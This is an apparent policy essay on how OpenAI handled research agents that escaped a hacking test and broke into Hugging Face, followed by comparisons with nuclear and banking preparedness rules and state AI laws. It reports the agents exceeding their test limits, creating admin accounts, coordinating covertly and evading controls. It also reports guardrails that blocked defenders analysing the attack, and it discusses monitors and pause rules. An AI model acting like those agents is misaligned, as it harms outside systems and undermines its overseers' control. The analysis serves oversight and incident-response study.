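But it would have been hard to find and read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents go through the records. A company can notice something like this in time only if automated monitors check the transcripts as they are produced.

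Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, so they did not assess how well the company responded and can't confirm its explanation of why it missed the warnings. OpenAI did give them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice, which is more open than most companies are after an accident.

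### What OpenAI already had on paper

OpenAI had most of the structures one would want, including the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee above it. It also had a Preparedness team, although the *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded it that July (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes the report.

OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which its Frontier Governance Framework summarises, came closest to what the company needed. Monitors, employees, users or journalists could alert the company to a possible incident. Staff would then follow the plan to decide whether it counted as an incident, how serious it was and which teams to tell. A separate plan covered cybersecurity.

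So the team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May had, in principle, somewhere to report it. OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security. On 5 July, for example, responders correctly handled the incident as a security problem and repaired the server competently, but researchers who study misaligned behaviour might have asked what the agents would do next.

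The Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control, including a model that evades its developer's controls. But it is concerned with severe harms, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of event the framework covers, but it fell far below that threshold. A company that looks mainly for catastrophes can miss the smaller failures that come before them.

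Responders also had no agreed list of agent behaviours that should make them stop a test. OpenAI has since promised to settle who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that people had been unsure. OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

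### From 20 July, a much better response

Once staff understood the scale of the problem, they moved quickly. In the first hours of 20 July they shut down processes the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled the places where the agents had been leaving messages. They blocked all runs of the hacking test and cut research workloads off from the outside network. OpenAI also brought in outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, and executives received regular reports.

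OpenAI found the connection and told Hugging Face the same day, then told the public a day later. Early disclosure risks getting details wrong, and within a week OpenAI (2026) had to add details to its first statement, including that the agents had used accounts on four other services. Disclosing early was still the right choice because it let other companies start checking their own systems. The full technical report followed 36 days after the first announcement, well within the three months Hallett recommended for a report on an exercise.

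OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to announce the problem. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but on 29 July, nine days after containment began, it found another version still running. OpenAI had no single system for finding and halting everything a given model was doing, and it has since built one. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that covers every research workload in which a model produces output, and stops the output even if Control Room itself fails.

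This is the source of the 35-second figure for halting a model, and it is an improvement. But the 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene. In May, June and early July, the delay came before that decision, so halting the model faster would have made no difference.

We also cannot tell how much of the good work on 20 July came from preparation. OpenAI is a rich company with very capable engineers, who might have done nearly as well without a plan. But preparation could have saved time by providing contact details, practised roles or an existing relationship with an outside security firm. OpenAI's reports list what people did but include little about whether they had learned it from the plan.

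### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face, which was much smaller than OpenAI and had no warning, contained the intrusion about two days after the agents first got in. It cut off their access on 13 July, replaced credentials and began reconstructing what had happened. It disclosed the intrusion publicly three days later, without knowing who was responsible, and published a detailed technical timeline on 27 July, a month before OpenAI published its own.

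Comparing two days with 55 would be unfair to OpenAI, because an intruder in a company's live systems is plainly unwelcome, whereas OpenAI had to recognise that agents told to hack one target were hacking another. Hugging Face also had some luck. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, and nobody knows why. The attack had therefore lost much of its strength before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

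A fairer comparison begins on 16 July, when both companies could have suspected something. Hugging Face had by then published news of an unusual attack by an AI agent. OpenAI had found its own agents loose on the internet less than two months earlier and had closed a security incident involving them nine days before. Yet it didn't make the connection until its own alert three days later. If someone at OpenAI had been responsible for comparing outside incidents with the company's recent tests, a phone call on 16 July might have been enough to connect the two.

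Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face's team first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The models' safety guardrails blocked much of the work, and the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Other companies should learn from this weakness in Hugging Face's response.

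AI companies build such guardrails to stop attackers, but here the safeguards also made it harder to respond to an attack, because a defender examining malicious code asks many of the same questions as the person who wrote it. AI companies can easily prevent this by approving trusted defenders for wider access beforehand, which OpenAI did for Hugging Face only afterwards. A security team could find out whether it needs this access by spending an afternoon working through an old attack with its usual tools.

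### The 30-minute rule and the other August reforms

OpenAI's reforms in August targeted most of these failures. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan, with a response for each level of severity. Staff must escalate behaviours including attempts to get round the limits on a test and unauthorised cooperation between agents, both of which people saw in May and June. The procedure will also name the teams that must respond and the people who may stop a run or approve restarting it.

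The best-known change is the 30-minute rule, which requires staff to pause work if they can't rule out a real problem within that time. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting the behaviour, so an hour could pass between detection and the pause. It is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for the most serious problems.

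Pausing by default makes sense when a pause costs little compared with a break-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause costs $100,000 in lost time, that a break-in would cost $20 million, and that pausing would prevent it. Staff should then pause if they think the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%:

$100,000 ÷ $20,000,000 = 0.005

An engineer who was 98% sure on 27 June that the agents' behaviour would cause no harm should still have stopped the test. But a rule strict enough to require this could lead to 199 needless pauses for every useful one. After a few dozen needless pauses, staff will be tempted to declare the next alarm false so that they can get back to work.

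The June alert also exposes a possible loophole in the new rule. The alert was correct, since the agents really were doing something suspicious, but responders could explain it as part of a hacking test, and someone might treat an explained alarm as a false one. The list of behaviours that require escalation should prevent this, provided that responders know it well enough to use it in the middle of the night.

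OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the agents and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, and a day would have been ample for a process meant to take an hour. However, OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so it would be strange if they missed it. They may do worse with new kinds of behaviour. There may also be less time to respond next time. In this incident, more than 50 agents exchanged over a thousand messages on the main message board within three hours of the first one.

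Under the plan, OpenAI will have its own models attack its research systems continually, which should find many technical weaknesses. Surprisingly, the part on incident response doesn't mention exercises for the people who answer the alerts. These responders now have new roles, a new list of triggers and half an hour to make a decision, and the evidence on small teams suggests that they should practise.

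### Rewriting the framework

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin attributes the decision to both the break-in and the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. The two events exposed different problems, since Astra's abilities triggered OpenAI's existing rules for models in development, while the model involved in the break-in had never triggered them.

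After the incident, OpenAI set up a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, describes the process and came with six reports covering the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe it as a new process for reporting problems inside the company. A team that saw agents breaking out of a test would now have a more obvious place to report it. On 28 September, OpenAI made the investigation of misalignment incidents one of the three parts of its guidelines for safety documentation during training.

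These changes shift attention from a model's capabilities to its actual behavior. A capability threshold is poorly suited to catching misbehavior, because a model well below the threshold can still misbehave.

### Did the framework fail, or was it pointed at something else?

OpenAI responded badly before 19 July, when it lacked triggers and shared information, and well afterwards, when it could draw on its committees, plans and experts. The delays show that these gaps did harm, but not that the plans OpenAI already had improved the later response. Supporters of preparation can cite both periods as evidence, but their explanation would fit almost any outcome. We can't learn whether preparation helps if we judge how prepared a company was by how well it responded.

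A harsher explanation is that the framework had not made OpenAI ready. The company had had it since December 2023, yet staff still failed to act on three warnings. The safety drills that OpenAI dropped from the framework in 2025 might have shown whether a worried team knew whom to tell. But the framework had achieved something. OpenAI's products had safeguards that the models in these tests lacked. In a later experiment, adding just the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure.

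That experiment favours another explanation, that OpenAI had prepared for releases. OpenAI required safeguards during development only for Critical models. The main model in the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody had to present evidence to the Safety Advisory Group that it was safe enough.

Another problem with the framework was that its protections could come too late. It required OpenAI to protect a model during development if OpenAI knew the model was Critical, and OpenAI had not designated any model Critical by July. But OpenAI learns how capable a model is by running tests like this one, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, so the most dangerous moment may come before the result that would require protection. A better rule would base the protections for a test on the most the model might plausibly be able to do.

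The focus on releases explains the missing monitors well, but it explains less well why employees' observations failed to reach the leaders who needed them. Employees noticed the agents' behaviour twice before July, and the incident plan let them raise concerns whether or not a launch was near. The failure suggests that the company had written the plan but not practised it. OpenAI most likely built good safeguards where its framework required them and gave much less attention to response capacity in every area.

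### What evidence would settle it

OpenAI's internal records from late May would help most in judging how prepared it was. If the team reported what it saw and somebody decided that the plan didn't cover research models, the focus on releases was to blame. If the team didn't know about the plan, or assumed that somebody else had reported the problem, OpenAI had failed to make following the plan routine. It would also matter whether the company had ever held the drills described in its 2023 framework, and whether the people on call in June had taken part.

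The records from 20 July could show whether preparation explains the faster response. Investigators could also ask responders whether they opened the incident plan, whether its contacts and roles were correct, and which steps they had to improvise. If they never looked at the plan, the faster response was mostly due to their skill.

The incident can also be compared with warnings about models that OpenAI was about to release. In July 2025 OpenAI switched on biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent as a precaution, and in autumn 2026 it fixed the weak refusals that SecureBio found before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Both cases suggest that OpenAI acts on warnings when a release is near. But both warnings came from planned tests, and somebody was waiting to read the results. A closer comparison to the Hugging Face incident would be an unexpected alert about a model nearing release, when nobody had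 planned to make a decision.

The reforms will be easier to judge, because OpenAI can measure the time between the first sign of trouble and the decision to pause. In September, it paused training again after agents exceeded their instructions. If it published the date on which an employee or a monitor first detected that behaviour, outsiders could compare the delay with the 55 days before July's containment. OpenAI could also measure its response time with an unannounced drill, without waiting for agents to misbehave.

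## Does preparation last when no law requires it?

OpenAI promised most of its reforms within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, while the story was still in the news and OpenAI's executives were paying attention. Keeping the reforms going will be harder, because the company will have to train the on-call staff and pay for the monitoring even in years when nothing goes wrong and the same people and computers could be working on the next model.

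Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 5% chance each year of an incident that does $200 million of damage, and that a response team costing $2 million a year would halve the damage. The team is worth funding because it would prevent an average of $5 million of damage a year (0.05 × $100 million). But the chance of three years passing without an incident is 86%. An executive who funds the team for three years and then leaves will probably have spent $6 million with no visible benefit, while one who cuts it will probably look like a good manager. British officials made a similar choice when they moved pandemic planners to Brexit work.

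The company might even be right to cut the team, if it considers only its own interests. If customers, other companies and the public bear 70% of the damage, the team saves the company $1.5 million a year but costs $2 million. Better management could solve the first problem, but the second needs outside pressure, such as a law or the threat of a lawsuit. So preparation may depend on rules even if the rules never stop a company from releasing anything.

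### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported a similar cut at OpenAI, which it said had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in. The team's job was to assess whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. According to Constantin's account of the report, OpenAI handed the work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and the company described the change as a way to streamline before selling shares to the public.

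An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. Dent understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led preparedness (*OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, 2026).

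The two accounts agree that specialists within the company handle the separate risks, but disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. This matters because OpenAI's trouble in July arose partly because nobody combined what different people had seen. According to OpenAI, Jain can combine this information, but she is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety work. Putting specialists closer to the researchers could also help them build better safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether that benefit outweighs any loss in combining what the specialists see.

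The dispute does show how easily a company can reorganise this work without telling anyone, which a nuclear power station could not do with its emergency staff. OpenAI had also dissolved its mission alignment team earlier in 2026 and moved the seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team promoted the company's mission and didn't handle emergencies, so its closure is weak evidence about readiness.

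### Nuclear exercises after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Local officials had plans to evacuate people within five miles, but within a few days they had to plan for 10 miles and then 20. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules the following year. A plant can now get an operating licence only if the NRC finds "reasonable assurance" that people nearby can be protected in an emergency.

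Each plant has to hold a large exercise every two years, usually with the state and local authorities responsible for the surrounding ten miles. NRC inspectors assess the plant's staff, and FEMA assesses the state and local officials. Plant staff have 15 minutes to recognise and classify an emergency once the signs are available, and another 15 minutes to notify the authorities.

Plants also report how often their staff classify emergencies, notify the authorities and recommend protective action correctly and on time. The score covers drills, exercises and real events over two years. If it falls below 90%, the NRC steps up its inspections. A second score measures how many key responders have recently taken part in a drill, so a plant can't rely on the same few experienced people.

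If local authorities fail a critical part of an exercise, they normally have about four months to fix the fault and demonstrate the fix. If the NRC decides that it no longer has reasonable assurance, and nobody fixes the problem within four months, it must consider shutting the reactor down. In 1983, the agency came close to closing the Indian Point reactors north of New York City over gaps in local planning, but let them keep running after the state stepped in.

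Plants usually score above 90%, but this is limited evidence of improvement. They calculate their own scores, though inspectors check them, and there are no similar plants without the duty to compare them with. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, so nobody has used the evacuation plans for the disaster they were written for. But officials in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, used the local nuclear plan in 1985 to evacuate about 10,000 people from toxic fumes after a fire at a sewage works. That suggests the planning was useful, but one case isn't enough to tell how much it helped.

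Even a regulator that can close a reactor may let known faults persist. In February 2000, a steam generator tube failed at Indian Point 2, and the NRC found several faults in the staff's emergency response. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported the next year that inspectors had already found weaknesses in the plant's emergency preparations and that the owner had not fully corrected them. Britain also let known faults persist after its pandemic exercises.

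The exercises had also become predictable because most built up to a large release of radiation. In 2011, the NRC told plants to vary their scenarios over an eight-year cycle and to include an armed attack, an emergency that escalates quickly, and one with little or no release.

The evidence that compulsory exercises made people better at their jobs is therefore modest, but the evidence that a law can keep them practising is much stronger. American plants have held these exercises for more than 40 years, through changes of owner and long periods without a serious accident. It is hard to believe that every plant would have done so voluntarily.

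### Credit Suisse's unused plan

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made large banks prepare for their own failure, so that a bank could fail without the public having to rescue it or its customers losing access to their money. In the United States, each bank writes a plan, often called a living will, and regulators judge it. In April 2016, the regulators jointly rejected the plans of five large banks. They also rejected Wells Fargo's revised plan, and that December they barred the bank from some kinds of expansion until it corrected the faults, which it did within a few months.

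In Switzerland, the bank writes a recovery plan for getting out of trouble and an emergency plan for keeping its essential Swiss services running. The financial regulator, FINMA, writes the resolution plan, which sets out how to restructure the whole bank. The plan for Credit Suisse relied mainly on a "bail-in", which cancels the shareholders' stake and turns some of the bank's bonds into new shares, so that investors bear the losses.

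In March 2023, Credit Suisse's customers withdrew tens of billions of francs within days. On 19 March, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion francs, with large amounts of public support, instead of carrying out the resolution plan. Silicon Valley Bank had failed in California nine days earlier, and the authorities feared that a bail-in of a global bank would spread panic. A sale would also give customers a clear answer before markets opened on Monday.

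The plan itself had weaknesses. A bail-in replaces lost capital, but Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and was mainly losing its customers' trust. The restructured bank would have needed a great deal of emergency cash, and Switzerland had not yet passed a law letting the government guarantee it, so the government had to create the guarantee by emergency decree that week. Lawyers also saw risks in converting bonds held by American investors, because US securities law might apply.

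The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and finance ministries, reviewed the case in October 2023 and concluded that years of planning had still given the Swiss an alternative they could have carried out. In its own review, published that December, FINMA likewise reported that it had prepared a restructuring. The planning had also given regulators in Switzerland, the United States and Britain a standing group for discussing the bank, so they already knew one another when the crisis came.

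The alternative was probably useful even though nobody used it, because the authorities could have tried it before Monday if the talks with UBS had collapsed on Sunday afternoon. It may also have helped them bargain, although UBS still got the bank cheaply and with a federal guarantee against up to 9 billion francs of losses. But neither reviewer was neutral, since FINMA was examining its own work and the Financial Stability Board had set the international standards behind the plan. A sceptic can reasonably say that the plan failed at its main task because nobody dared to use it.

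FINMA had for years required Credit Suisse to prepare for a crisis, but when one came it needed to know which measures would work by Monday morning. It later promised to check more closely whether banks' emergency measures were ready to carry out, and asked for more power over the banks, including the power to fine them.

### What the law now asks of AI developers

The new AI laws mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents, so they are closer to the bank rules than to the nuclear ones. The first American example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve the heaviest duties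 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes their scopes as identical.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's code, by contrast, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are meeting binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and the fines come from the Act.

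| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use since 2025; the AI Act allows fines from August 2026 |
| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes, if it is a large developer | Yes, if it is a large developer | Yes, if it has signed the code |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
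| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must staff hold emergency exercises? | No | No | No |

Under the voluntary system, developers had no legal duty to follow their own frameworks. A large developer in California must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, and the state can sue if the developer ignores it. The framework must cover how the company responds to critical safety incidents and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The people who do that work can cite these requirements when somebody wants to cut their budget.

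But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it. California's SB 53 requires it only to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. That addresses Zhu's complaint about companies revising their policies silently and leaves room for the flexibility Karnofsky wants, but a company can still openly drop a useful commitment. SB 53 also requires the company to describe only how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

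Making frameworks enforceable may also encourage companies to write them vaguely, since a vague commitment is harder to break. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Its lawyers now have a good reason to ask for clearer wording, which could be either stricter or weaker.

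The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The European limit would allow a €300 million fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A small fine can still matter if the lawsuit embarrasses the company or reveals its internal records, but a company that cared only about the money could treat California's penalty as a fee.

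### The incident SB 53 didn't cover

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the law didn't cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. He had written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

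The gap comes from how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm has to reach roughly the threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, such as $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without any harm, but only if the deception also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether that last category covers a break-in that hurt nobody, but the law plainly wasn't written for one.

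The reporting deadlines would have mattered too. If the compromised server that OpenAI found on 5 July had been a reportable incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the break-in began, and California's 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after it ended. Even a report by 8 July would have helped only if someone in the government had read it and called OpenAI quickly. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told the public within about a day, faster than either law would have required.

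Another part of SB 53 might have helped in May. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers. If an employee reports one, the developer must update them each month on its response. But the law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so a researcher who happened to notice agents exchanging messages might not qualify.

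Public enforcement has so far consisted of investigations. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The announcement refers to compliance with California's laws in general. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August, after joining other states in a letter demanding answers from OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Only California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws by October (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so Alabama must be relying on other powers.

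These investigations could still improve preparation, because OpenAI's lawyers will have to find out who knew what in May and June. But staff who expect a subpoena may write less down, and an honest after-action review depends on people admitting their mistakes.

The laws that require preparation may not last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, although lawmakers increasingly agree that developers should publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a company that prepares only because the state requires it could lose its reason to prepare if Congress passed an overriding law.

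### When compulsory preparation becomes paperwork

Companies can satisfy a legal duty to prepare without actually preparing. The law required BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico, but the plan was still a fantasy document. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an early assessment of the frameworks, warned that developers might "check the boxes" instead of using their judgement about when a model had become dangerous. This was a prediction about AI developers, but companies in other industries have treated preparation this way.

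Requiring exercises doesn't fully solve the problem either. Japan's nuclear authorities held regular drills before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. The parliamentary investigation found that these drills had become largely cosmetic and didn't account for a severe accident, or for an earthquake and a nuclear emergency at the same time.

American nuclear exercises seem to have held up better because outsiders watch what people do and can demand another attempt, though the Indian Point case shows that this doesn't always work. An inspector can see a shift supervisor miss a 15-minute deadline, which she couldn't learn from the supervisor's manual. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. Even if its staff read these summaries carefully, they may not learn whether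 anyone at the company can stop a training run overnight.

Some of this could change without a new law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. New York's new oversight office can also write regulations requiring more reporting, including after a critical safety incident. It could use that power to ask for after-action reviews, though its power to order a company to hold a drill is less clear.

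### Does feeling prepared lead to more risk?

Even good preparation can backfire if it makes people bolder. A safeguard that halves the chance of an accident in each test, from 2% to 1%, makes a company safer if it runs the same number of tests. But if the company runs three times as many, its expected number of accidents rises by half. The extra tests may be worth the risk, but the company would be wrong to say that the safeguard had reduced its accidents.

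Studies of drivers give mixed evidence on whether safety measures encourage risk-taking. In a trial in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and observers found that drivers with the brakes drove more aggressively. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws saved lives, with no sign that drivers had cancelled out the benefit by taking more risks. A driver feels anti-lock brakes working and can use them to drive faster, whereas a seat belt does nothing noticeable until a crash. If this explains the difference, an annual staff drill is probably less likely to encourage risk-taking than a classifier that lets a company release a model sooner.

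Flood defences are closer to the decisions AI companies make. Raymond Burby showed in 2006 that the US Army Corps of Engineers, in justifying its hurricane levees around New Orleans, expected 79% of the benefits to come from new building on land the levees would protect. People moved in, and Katrina flooded many of their homes. The levees stopped smaller floods, but they also led more people to live where a large one could reach them.

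If-then commitments work in a similar way, because they let a company go ahead with a more dangerous model once it has built the required safeguards. That is their purpose, and it does no harm if the safeguards are as good as the company thinks. OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests on 7 July shows what can happen when they aren't. Staff might have waited longer if they had been less sure of their repairs.

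Governments can become complacent too. The Federation of American Scientists worried that voluntary frameworks would make legislation seem less urgent, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says companies did use them to argue against stricter rules. But California's legislators still passed SB 53, writing into it that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, and that the state needed to make reporting compulsory because not every developer's reporting was good enough. The voluntary frameworks made this law easier to write, though it was narrower than the one Newsom had vetoed a year earlier.
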